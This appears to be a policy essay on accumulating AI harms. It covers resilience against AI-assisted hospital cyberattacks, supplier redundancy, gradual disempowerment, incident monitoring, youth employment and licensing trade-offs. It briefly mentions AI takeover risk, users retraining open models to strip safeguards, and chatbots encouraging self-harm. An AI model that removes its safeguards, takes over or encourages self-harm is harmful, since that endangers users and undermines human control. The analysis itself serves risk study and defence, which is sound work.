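Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder by denying people something they need for it, or deters them by threatening punishment. Defence makes the use less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal its secrets. The company can keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents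 among the real ones so that a thief cannot rely on what was stolen (remedy).

A society also has to keep choosing new responses as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle in which a society assesses the risks, chooses responses, then puts them in place and measures their effects, which leads back to a new assessment. They use "resilience" for the capacity to keep this cycle going. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include withstanding a shock and recovering from it. The broader sense fits the accumulative model better because a society has to survive the next shock to use what it has learned.

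### Attacks on hospitals, taken through the cycle

The first step is to work out how AI would lead to harm, and how often. At a hospital, for example, attackers could use AI to break into the network, the hospital could lose its records and some of its equipment, and patients could be treated late or elsewhere. Attackers already use AI to break into networks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (December 5, 2026) described campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, in which attackers used AI tools to automate most of an intrusion, from scouting the network to taking the data out. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for all AI.) The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that involved automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks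 targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Health care is the sector that hackers attack most, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*.

The harm to patients is harder to count. The Health Management Academy found 65 cyberattacks that had disrupted hospital care since 2022, Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*. The Academy relied on news reports and announcements, and some of the incidents had never been reported to the federal government. The true number is probably higher, and the count can't show how much AI has added to the total.

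Two cyberattacks in October 2026 show what the harm looks like, whether or not the attackers used AI. At the University of New Mexico's health system, ambulances went to other hospitals for about two hours, and the system suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). Staff were told to turn off and unplug every desktop computer. Services began to return late that afternoon. At a small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, staff switched to paper while the hospital replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). The emergency room stayed open, but critical patients had to go elsewhere.

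The second step is to choose responses. For avoidance, governments can agree to pursue attackers across borders, though the threat of prosecution is weak against people nobody can identify. For defence, hospitals can require a second proof of identity at login and use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. The FBI lists fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI-run attack. A hospital that reviews its security alerts each morning would discover such an attack too late, so it may need a system that cuts off infected machines automatically. Remedies include offline copies of patient records, backup power, paper forms, and agreements with neighbouring hospitals to take ambulances.

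A rough calculation helps in choosing among these. The expected disruption per year is

attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × days lost per success

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts to cause harm, defence reduces their chance of success, and remedy reduces the resulting damage. Suppose a hospital faces four serious attempts a year to shut down its records, each with a 5% chance of causing a ten-day outage. It can expect to lose two days a year, and halving the number of attempts, their chance of success or the length of the outage would save one day. If better AI doubled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, the expected loss would rise to eight days a year. A backup system that restored the records in two days instead of ten would cut that loss to 1.6 days, and it would have cut the original two days to 0.4.

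The backup removes four fifths of the loss in both cases, and nobody had to predict how the attacks would change. This is an advantage because unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes this difficulty as the main challenge in the field. The backup helps only if attackers can't reach it too, so the copies have to be offline.

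The third step is to measure whether the responses work, and then expand, change or drop them. Bernardi and colleagues mention controlled trials as one way to evaluate a response, but a trial that relied on real attacks would provide very little evidence. Sixty-five disruptive attacks in almost five years is about 13 a year, across around 6,000 hospitals in the United States. If 500 hospitals installed a new backup system and 500 others did not, each group could expect about one such attack in a year, so it would be hard to tell even a very good system from a useless one.

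A rehearsal would be much more informative. Researchers could choose at random which hospitals get the new system first, have every hospital in the trial switch off its records for a day under supervision, and compare how long each takes to return to safe service. That would be a fair test of remedies and of some defences. It wouldn't show whether prosecutions deter anyone, so funders will probably have better evidence about remedies than about avoidance.

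The cycle also has to be quick. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, so a hospital that takes two years to complete the three steps will be measuring its defences against outdated attacks. Developers can help by releasing a model in stages, so that defenders get it first.

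### Redundancy

Redundancy means having backup ways to perform a vital function when the usual one fails. A hospital or power company that relies on AI can maintain manual procedures, contract with several AI suppliers, or keep staff who can still do the work themselves.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, recommends that operators of power grids and other infrastructure stay able to return to manual or older methods if they can no longer trust their AI. This costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and the old method will usually be slower. But an operator that has redesigned its whole system around AI will find a failure extremely difficult to handle, because it has no older method to return to.

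Having several suppliers looks like a cheaper answer, and the arithmetic for it seems very good at first. Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat first. It has contracts with three suppliers, and each one's service is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of the time, or once in a million. Over a year that adds up to about 32 seconds.

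Now suppose that 10% of each supplier's failures come from a cause that takes down all three at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause is present 10% of 1% of the time, which is 0.1%. The chance that all three fail is then

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, which is nearly nine hours a year. The three suppliers are still better than one, which would be down for more than three and a half days a year. But they improve matters about tenfold, where the hospital may have thought it was buying a ten-thousandfold improvement.

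A mediocre fallback of a different kind would help far more than a fourth supplier of the same kind, which would hardly help because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Suppose the nurses can sort patients by hand, and this works 95% of the times the hospital needs it. If it fails independently of the AI services, the chance of having no working method falls to 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000.

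Shared causes are common in computing. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Two companies with different suppliers could fail on the same morning because both suppliers used CrowdStrike. AI services can also share a data centre, a cloud provider or an underlying model, and a customer may not know that they do. An attacker has good reason to look for the shared component, so the 10% in the example could be much higher in a deliberate attack than in past outages. A buyer can reduce the overlap by asking suppliers what they depend on and by staggering updates across its systems.

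Some shared causes are not technical. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports were ready to resume operations fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. The hospital in the example would have the same problem if an attack also stopped the trains. Diverting ambulances also depends on other services working. It helped in New Mexico because other hospitals were working, though the university runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, the highest US grade. It would not help if an attack hit every hospital in the region.

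Manual fallbacks need people who know how to use them, and AI may erode those skills without anyone deciding to remove the fallback. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and workers stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take over the task, which can be well before AI actually does. A nurse who has sorted patients by hand every day for ten years is a good fallback, but one who learned it in a single training course may not be. If the chance that sorting by hand fails rises from 5% to 50%, the chance of having no working method rises from one in 20,000 to one in 2,000, even though the AI hasn't changed. To preserve the skill, hospitals would have to let staff do some of the work without AI on ordinary days and accept that it takes longer.

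Redundancy may also cause accidents. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in plants, aircraft and ships. Perrow thought that some accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, especially when processes run too fast for people to step in. Adding another alarm may only create "three more unexpected interactions". A program that switches automatically among three AI suppliers can itself break, and its failure could cut off access to all three. This argument applies more to elaborate automatic backups than to paper forms, which interact with very little.

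Jackson would add "firebreaks", which stop a failure from spreading. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that an agent that mistakenly tries to buy a part thousands of times buys only a few. It can also restrict which systems the agent may enter, and keep a way to switch it off. Containing a failure is harder in a data centre. If one customer's AI is disrupting the local power grid, the operator may have to shut down the whole building, including systems other people depend on, unless it has prepared a way to find and isolate that AI. Local emergency services may also lack the legal authority to order the shutdown, and Jackson wants them to check whether they have it before an emergency happens.

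### Losing influence without a shock

These measures prepare for something to go wrong, so they help most if accumulating harm ends in a shock. They do little against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any failure. Retained skills are a partial exception, because doctors who could still run a hospital without its AI can better challenge its decisions, and their employer has more reason to listen to them.

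Kulveit and colleagues propose measures to restrict the influence of AI and strengthen that of people. The restrictions include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI from acting on its own in certain fields, and limit its ability to own assets or trade in markets. Bernardi and colleagues similarly propose keeping AI decision-makers out of high-stakes roles until they have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of a new medicine. They also cite a 2023 US bill that would have required human control over the launch of nuclear weapons.

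A legal requirement for human approval can become a formality. An official who has to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. People also tend to defer to automated advice, which Bernardi and colleagues call automation bias. To exercise real judgment, the official would need enough time to examine each case, enough knowledge to disagree with the AI, and no penalty for disagreeing. These conditions make the process slower and more expensive, which gives the employer a reason to weaken them.

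Kulveit and colleagues also propose a tax on revenue from AI. Some of the money would go to people who have lost income, and some would subsidise human work in important sectors so that people keep a role there. But AI keeps getting cheaper, so the tax needed to keep human work competitive would keep rising. Suppose a person handles an insurance claim for $30 and an AI does it for $10. The tax would have to take two thirds of a $30 price to put the two on an equal footing. If the AI's cost falls to $5, the tax would have to take five sixths. A government could choose a lower tax and make up the difference with subsidies, but the subsidy for each claim would also have to keep growing.

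The tax could also make a political problem worse, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. A government funded by AI revenue already needs its citizens less, and if it also pays their income, it gains economic power over them. How the government spends the money therefore matters. Subsidised work at least keeps people doing something others need, whereas a government can cut monthly payments to people who have no other income and little means of resisting. Payments may still be necessary, but they protect people's living standards better than their influence.

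Kulveit and colleagues say that restrictions on AI will probably serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value is lost to a restriction, the more companies gain by getting around it. Countries that keep people in charge may also fall behind those that don't, until the most powerful economies are the ones whose citizens have the least say. They conclude that restrictions can succeed only with international coordination.

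That puts more weight on strengthening people's influence, where the proposals are more ambitious and less definite. They include faster and more representative democratic processes, requirements that people be able to understand AI-written laws and decisions, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests as fast as the systems they deal with operate. A delegate is useful only if it faithfully represents its user, so the proposal depends on the technical alignment work that the decisive model recommends. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that more voting is not enough, because if AI shapes what people believe and want, direct democracy could bring that influence directly into government.

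"Gradual Disempowerment" states that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and its list of interventions supports this. A government could enact the proposed restrictions soon, though they may not last. Nobody has worked out most of the details of stronger participation, which might last.

### Evidence that resilience programmes work

Bengio and colleagues, a group of over 100 experts from more than 30 countries, concluded in February 2026 that efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as plans for responding to a cyberattack, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. The group found little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against harms from AI, and many have had no systematic evaluation.

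Bengio and colleagues cite indirect evidence from research on disasters, climate and health, which suggests that resilience measures can make societies less vulnerable to technological failures and help them recover. How well this evidence applies to AI depends on the measure. Restoring a hospital's records from an offline copy is much the same job whether a person or an AI agent destroyed the originals. The evidence applies less well to teaching the public to recognise fake videos, because the fakes get better every year and last year's course may teach people to look for faults that have since disappeared.

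The closest thing to a direct result is a single case from 2025, when Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps researchers find unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one. This shows that such a tool can work, but not how many attacks it misses or whether similar tools help attackers just as much. Bengio and colleagues also reproduce a survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how well prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey measures confidence, which could be high even in a badly prepared country.

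Jackson's RAND paper, published in July 2026, makes a broader case for resilience. He expects "normal AI accidents", a steady run of failures that prevention cannot eliminate, and argues that countries and companies that cope well with them will gain an advantage. To illustrate, he compares a country that gets advanced AI first with a runner-up whose accident costs are 5% lower. In his two middle scenarios, where the costs of AI are close to its benefits, the runner-up eventually overtakes the leader.

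That result depends heavily on how large the accident costs are. Suppose the leader gets benefits worth 100 a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents, for a net gain of 5. If the runner-up's accidents cost 5% less, it gains 9.75 a year and makes up a four-year head start in a little over four years. If the leader's accidents cost only 20, the leader gains 80 and the runner-up 81, and catching up takes 320 years. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents are mild. The 5% reduction is also an assumption, and he cites no programme that has achieved it.

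He also deliberately leaves human extinction and global catastrophe out of his scenarios. In the worst one he considers, countries suffer repeated AI accidents that began elsewhere, much like the build-up of damage in the accumulative model. He doesn't ask whether that build-up could end in an irreversible collapse, so his paper gives a government sensible economic reasons to invest in resilience but little indication of how much existential risk this would remove.

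The lack of evaluation is partly a problem of incentives. A hospital that secures its network also protects the clinics and suppliers connected to it, but it pays the whole bill. Jackson points out that the hospital may still be attacked through those others if they stay careless. Bengio and colleagues expect people and organisations to underinvest for this reason. Evaluations have the same drawback, since most of their value goes to those who read the results, so governments and charities are the obvious funders for trials. Current evidence justifies paying for measures that have worked against similar harms, such as offline backups, and testing newer ones before expanding them.

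### Is "resilience" too broad to set priorities?

One could object that almost any spending counts as resilience, so deciding to support it barely narrows a funder's choices. Bengio and colleagues' examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, vaccine stockpiles, insurance and media literacy. The Singapore agenda includes defensive AI, public education and the ability of institutions to recover from disruption.

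The objection to the word is fair, but it applies much less to individual measures if their supporters say in advance what would count as failure. These tests are examples, and the right thresholds would depend on the organisation.

| Measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Offline backups | In a rehearsal, the hospital cannot restore its patient records within 24 hours |
| Paper procedures | In an unannounced drill, staff cannot keep emergency care going safely for three days |
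| Several AI suppliers | One outage stops two or more of them |
| Retained human skills | Staff perform worse without AI than they did a year earlier |
| Media literacy courses | Graduates are no better at telling real videos from fake ones, or start to reject real ones too |
| Human approval of AI decisions | Reviewers approve most of the errors that an auditor has planted |
| Tax on AI revenue to subsidise human work | People's share of decisions and paid work in the subsidised sectors keeps falling |

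A funder can use tests like these to stop paying for measures that don't work and to identify those that look successful for the wrong reason. A media literacy course that makes people suspicious of everything would reduce the number of fakes they believe, but it would also help any politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. An auditor should likewise check that reviewers accept good decisions as well as reject bad ones.

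Some proposals have no such test yet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest "making institutions more robust to human obsolescence", but it is hard to say what a parliament would look like if it had tried this and failed. The idea could still be useful, but money should go to researchers who can make it specific before it goes to a large programme.

A measure that passes its own test doesn't necessarily reduce existential risk. A hospital that restores its records in six hours has served its patients well, but keeping a society from collapsing would take many such successes, probably in the services that others need in order to recover. A hospital can use paper records for a few days, but it can't run for long without electricity, water or a way to reach its staff, and a power company can't easily restart a grid if its engineers have no working communications. Under the version of the model that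 ends in a shock, a funder who can pay for only a few backups should start with those services, even if an individual hospital has the more pressing need.

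## Can accumulating harm be measured early enough to act on?

Someone monitoring accumulating harm would have to record harms as they happen, work out which ones AI caused, add them up across sectors, and give warning while recovery is still possible. If a government needs three years to agree on a response and carry it out, even an accurate warning two years before collapse comes too late.

### Recording harm: incident databases

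Two public databases come closest to a general record of harm from AI. Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, where editors check them and group them into incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Some of that difference is duplication, because the OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that newspapers return to a week later can be counted as a second incident.

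A harm must meet six conditions to reach either database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was responsible, make a record that survives, and pass that record to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. The chances of meeting each condition multiply. To use invented figures, if a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of meeting each one, about 53% of such cases reach the database. If a slow, diffuse harm has a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% do. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

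Some slow harms would fail the last filter even if everybody knew about them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, but they counted only a "discrete event or episode" that reliable sources had already made public, which would exclude a ten-year decline in pupils' reading ability. Attribution was difficult even for the incidents they included. Two team members independently judged which failure had led to the harm, and their agreement on a sample of 150 incidents only just reached the level that statisticians accept for tentative conclusions.

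The databases also cover some companies much better than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

Even a rising count is hard to interpret, because

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), so the total had nearly doubled by the time Mengesha and colleagues counted. More use of AI, more dangerous AI and more attentive journalists could each explain the increase.

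Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for one harm, in which a user in the United States raises suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's published figures on how often its users raise these subjects and how well its models respond. They estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million. Bad responses therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while database entries grew sixfold. The researchers classified the trend as "mitigating" because the failure rate had fallen from 60% to 33%.

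That label could mislead someone worried about accumulation, because society has to absorb the total, which grew. The estimate also depends on one company's decision to publish, and it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, which both resemble harms in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported.

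Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. But the bias in news coverage probably changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, says that public attention to AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the number of reports could level off or fall while harm continued to rise.

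Mandatory reporting could fix some of this, but current laws mostly have other purposes. California's SB 53 applies to a few frontier developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, which are closer to the risks in the decisive model. The EU's AI Act requires a wider group of companies to report serious incidents, but those reports go to different authorities, and the law doesn't require anyone to combine or publish them.

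### Attributing harm: the case of young workers

Job loss should be one of the easier harms to attribute to AI, because governments and payroll companies already count jobs. In 2026, researchers in the United States and France examined whether AI was reducing employment among young people.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do, divides them into five groups, and compares employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

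They found no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it grew about 10%. The headline result combines the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. About eight of those 19 points come from growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

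Some evidence suggests that AI contributed to the gap. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, it remained when the researchers excluded technology firms, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Other evidence weakens that explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation "flawed" in response to an earlier version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused.

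The headline measure has also changed. Earlier versions of the study led with declines of 13% and then 16%, adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% figure is not adjusted this way, and the comparable figure for July 2025 is 15%. The gap has therefore grown by four percentage points in about a year, less than a comparison of the headlines would suggest.

In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues looked at people entering and leaving jobs. They found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21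 to 29.

But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Hiring can fall while total employment stays the same. If a firm of 100 people used to lose and hire 15 a year and now loses and hires 10, it still employs 100 but hires a third fewer newcomers. Tracking only total employment would not reveal that drop.

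Attributing a fall in employment to AI also depends heavily on the comparison group. In the American data, young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs, so its fall in more exposed jobs looks like an effect of AI. If employment had fallen by a similar amount in both kinds of job, a generally weak market for young workers would be a more natural explanation.

The American and French studies both find that young people are having more trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI, and that the change is mainly in hiring. Neither design rules out every other cause, so this is not conclusive evidence of harm from AI.

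The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

The timing is discouraging for anyone trying to measure harm early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and as of December 2026 researchers still disagree about its cause. Data on harms to public trust or democratic debate are much poorer. A government can take some steps without knowing what caused the gap, such as helping young people find a first job, but it would need better evidence to justify taxing AI as a remedy for youth unemployment.

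### Adding harms up: capacity indicators

Lost jobs, diverted ambulances and deceived voters cannot be measured in a common unit. One alternative is to measure how much harm a society could withstand, which *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means of responding to and recovering from a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the danger over the longer term.

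An assessor starts with a concept and looks for something measurable to stand in for it. For example, a country's ability to adapt to AI-assisted cyberattacks depends partly on whether its government follows good security practice, which the assessor can measure by the share of government bodies that meet the required standards. In Australia, which Gandhi and colleagues used as a trial case, that share was 15% in 2024.

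Other indicators for the same concept look much better. In the same assessment, 70% of Australian businesses reported taking preventive measures, and an international index placed the country in its top tier for cybersecurity. Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the indicators into a score. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no defined level of adequate resilience and no comparable results from other countries. Recent data were also often hard to find. One entry in their table is a B− that Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies, measured against a NATO standard.

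The 15% is still useful to an Australian minister, who can try to raise it and check again next year. Repeated measurements would also show whether capacity was declining. But the trial covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, and tracking the political and economic damage in the accumulative model would require a much broader set of indicators.

### Stress tests

Indicators describe the parts of a system separately, whereas a stress test estimates how they would fare under a particular shock. The US Federal Reserve runs stress tests for large banks. Officials write a scenario, such as a severe recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and property prices collapse. They estimate each bank's losses and income over the following nine quarters, then calculate how much capital it would have left. A bank that starts with capital worth 11% of its risk-weighted assets, loses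 8% and earns 2% ends with 5%. The minimum is 4.5%, so it passes narrowly. The results also help determine how much extra capital each bank must hold.

Testing banks one at a time can miss how trouble spreads between them. In an exercise that began in 2023, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would react to the same market shock, and examined how those reactions would affect one another. Vredenburgh's recommendation to stress-test whole systems exposed to AI is closer to this exercise than to tests of individual banks. She doesn't design such a test, and says that methods for measuring social systems' vulnerability to AI still need work.

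An infrastructure test could follow the banking one fairly closely. A government might ask hospitals, power companies and ambulance services what they would do if the country's largest AI provider went offline for a week, then compare the answers. If the hospitals plan to send patients elsewhere by ambulance, and the ambulance service depends on the same provider to dispatch its vehicles, the comparison would reveal a weakness that neither organisation could see alone.

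Unlike counting incidents, this kind of test doesn't require attributing past harm to AI. If essential services could last ten days without the provider in one year's test and only six in the next, they have become more fragile, whatever the reason.

Political institutions are harder to test because they have no equivalent of a capital ratio. Officials can rehearse their response to a fake recording of a candidate and time how long a correction takes to reach voters. It is much less clear how they would test whether citizens still trust one another enough to accept an election result.

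Money is another unit for comparing different harms. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks. These prices would help compare sudden losses in different sectors, but a gradual loss of political influence has no obvious insured value.

### Raising the alarm: slower recovery

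A system near a tipping point may recover more slowly from small disturbances. If so, its past measurements could contain a warning even when nobody knows where the tipping point is. A simple model shows why. Let x be the distance of some measure, such as public trust, from its usual level, and let

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + shock

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. At φ = 0.5, half of it has gone after one period. At φ = 0.9, that takes between six and seven periods. Successive values also become more alike, and in this model the correlation between one value and the next, called autocorrelation, is equal to φ.

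Slower recovery also makes the measure vary more, because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive. If the shocks are independent with variance s², the variance V of x settles where V = φ²V + s², which gives

V = s² / (1 − φ²)

It is 1.33s² at φ = 0.5 and 5.26s² at φ = 0.9. A monitor could therefore watch for autocorrelation and variance rising together.

Variance on its own can give a false alarm. If the shocks double in size while the speed of recovery stays the same, s² quadruples and the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original s². The slowdown produces almost the same increase. AI could plausibly make shocks larger, for example by making cyberattacks more effective, without slowing a society's recovery.

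Autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases but needs a lot of data. The standard error of an estimate of φ from n observations is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore need about 120 observations before the change and 120 after it to reach ordinary statistical significance. Collecting each set would take a little over two years with weekly data, or 30 years with a quarterly survey of public trust.

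Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought together the theory and early evidence in a 2009 review, *Early-warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, with examples from ecosystems, climate, medicine and finance. They warned of both missed transitions and false alarms. A large enough shock can push a system over without any gradual approach to a tipping point, leaving no signal to detect. Changes in outside disturbances can also distort the signals.

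Later studies support these cautions. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that researchers who look only at systems that collapsed can find apparent warning signals even when the collapse happened by chance. In *Early Warning Signals Have Limited Applicability to Empirical Lake Data* (2023), Duncan O'Brien and colleagues found that the methods performed poorly on real lakes, even though lakes are a standard example in the theory.

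The most relevant test used stock markets, where data are plentiful and people react to one another. A 2016 study by Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined major crashes in three American and two European share indices. Autocorrelation did not show the expected slowdown before the crashes. Variance did rise, which they attributed to stronger shocks, but they cautioned that rising variance could also give false alarms. These results are discouraging for monitoring social systems, since financial crises are Vredenburgh's main example of accumulative risk and few other social systems have daily data going back decades.

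Gradual disempowerment might produce no such signal. People could lose influence steadily without the economy or government becoming slower to recover from disturbances.

### The missing threshold

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that its complexity is "a key advantage", because a model that includes the connections between sectors can guide more targeted monitoring. Monitors could track critical thresholds, measure how harms compound and look for early signs of instability. She also recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

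This is a good reason to study the connections, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure them in time. The reply relies on critical thresholds, whose values Kasirzadeh leaves outside the scope of her paper. She suggests setting them through risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating. She also treats identifying early-warning signals as an open question. The objection therefore still holds against present monitoring, though it doesn't refute the accumulative hypothesis.

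Vredenburgh describes how a vague threshold can also prevent action. Each new use of AI adds very little risk and may bring a clear benefit, so a regulator who judges each use separately has reason to approve them all. Even a regulator who knows the threshold is close may be unable to show that the next approval would cross it.

Regulators could partly avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a level at which they will act, without claiming that it is the tipping point. The 4.5% minimum capital ratio for banks works this way. Officials chose it, and a bank at 4.4% will not necessarily fail. A government could likewise decide that if essential services cannot run for a week without their main AI provider, those services must add backups before using more AI. Choosing a level that leaves enough time to act is harder for AI than for banking, because bank regulators can learn from many past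 failures, while nobody has observed a society collapse from accumulated AI harms.

False alarms also limit what an alarm can justify. Suppose one year in 50 falls in the run-up to a collapse, and a monitor raises the alarm in 80% of those years and in 10% of safe ones. Over 1,000 years it would give 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about one alarm in seven would be real. That is enough to justify inspecting power grids or adding backup systems. A government would find it much harder to shut down widely used AI services on the same evidence, and by the time the evidence was stronger, a shutdown might come too late to help.

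## Where do measures for one model make the other danger worse?

Licensing the most capable AI systems may leave a few companies with a great deal of power. If a government compensates people who lose their jobs to AI, it may calm the anger that could have led to a ban on dangerous systems. If side effects like these are large, a measure that looks good under one model could raise the total risk.

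### Concentration of power

Most restrictions that follow from the decisive model limit how many organisations can build or hold powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions make other dangers worse. With fewer competitors, each remaining developer gains market power. More organisations come to depend on the same few models, so one flaw can expose them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers also have the deep access that safety work needs.

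Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition, open releases of models, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one, but they accept that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

An invented calculation shows how the two dangers pull against each other. Suppose each developer adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a takeover. Suppose also that the chance of some developer becoming too powerful for voters and courts to control is 30% divided by the number of developers. With n developers, the total risk in percentage points is roughly

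2n + 30/n

The total is lowest, at 15.5 points, when n = √(30 ÷ 2), or about four developers. If each developer added only 0.1 points to the chance of a takeover, the best number would be about 17 and the total about 3.5 points. Two people who agree on how both dangers work can therefore want very different numbers of licences if they disagree about how much each developer adds to the chance of a takeover.

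Narayanan and Kapoor recommend shifting focus from takeover to harms such as inequality, surveillance and lost trust, and they write that this shift roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. But they note that her account of accumulative risk still relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They also think these harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

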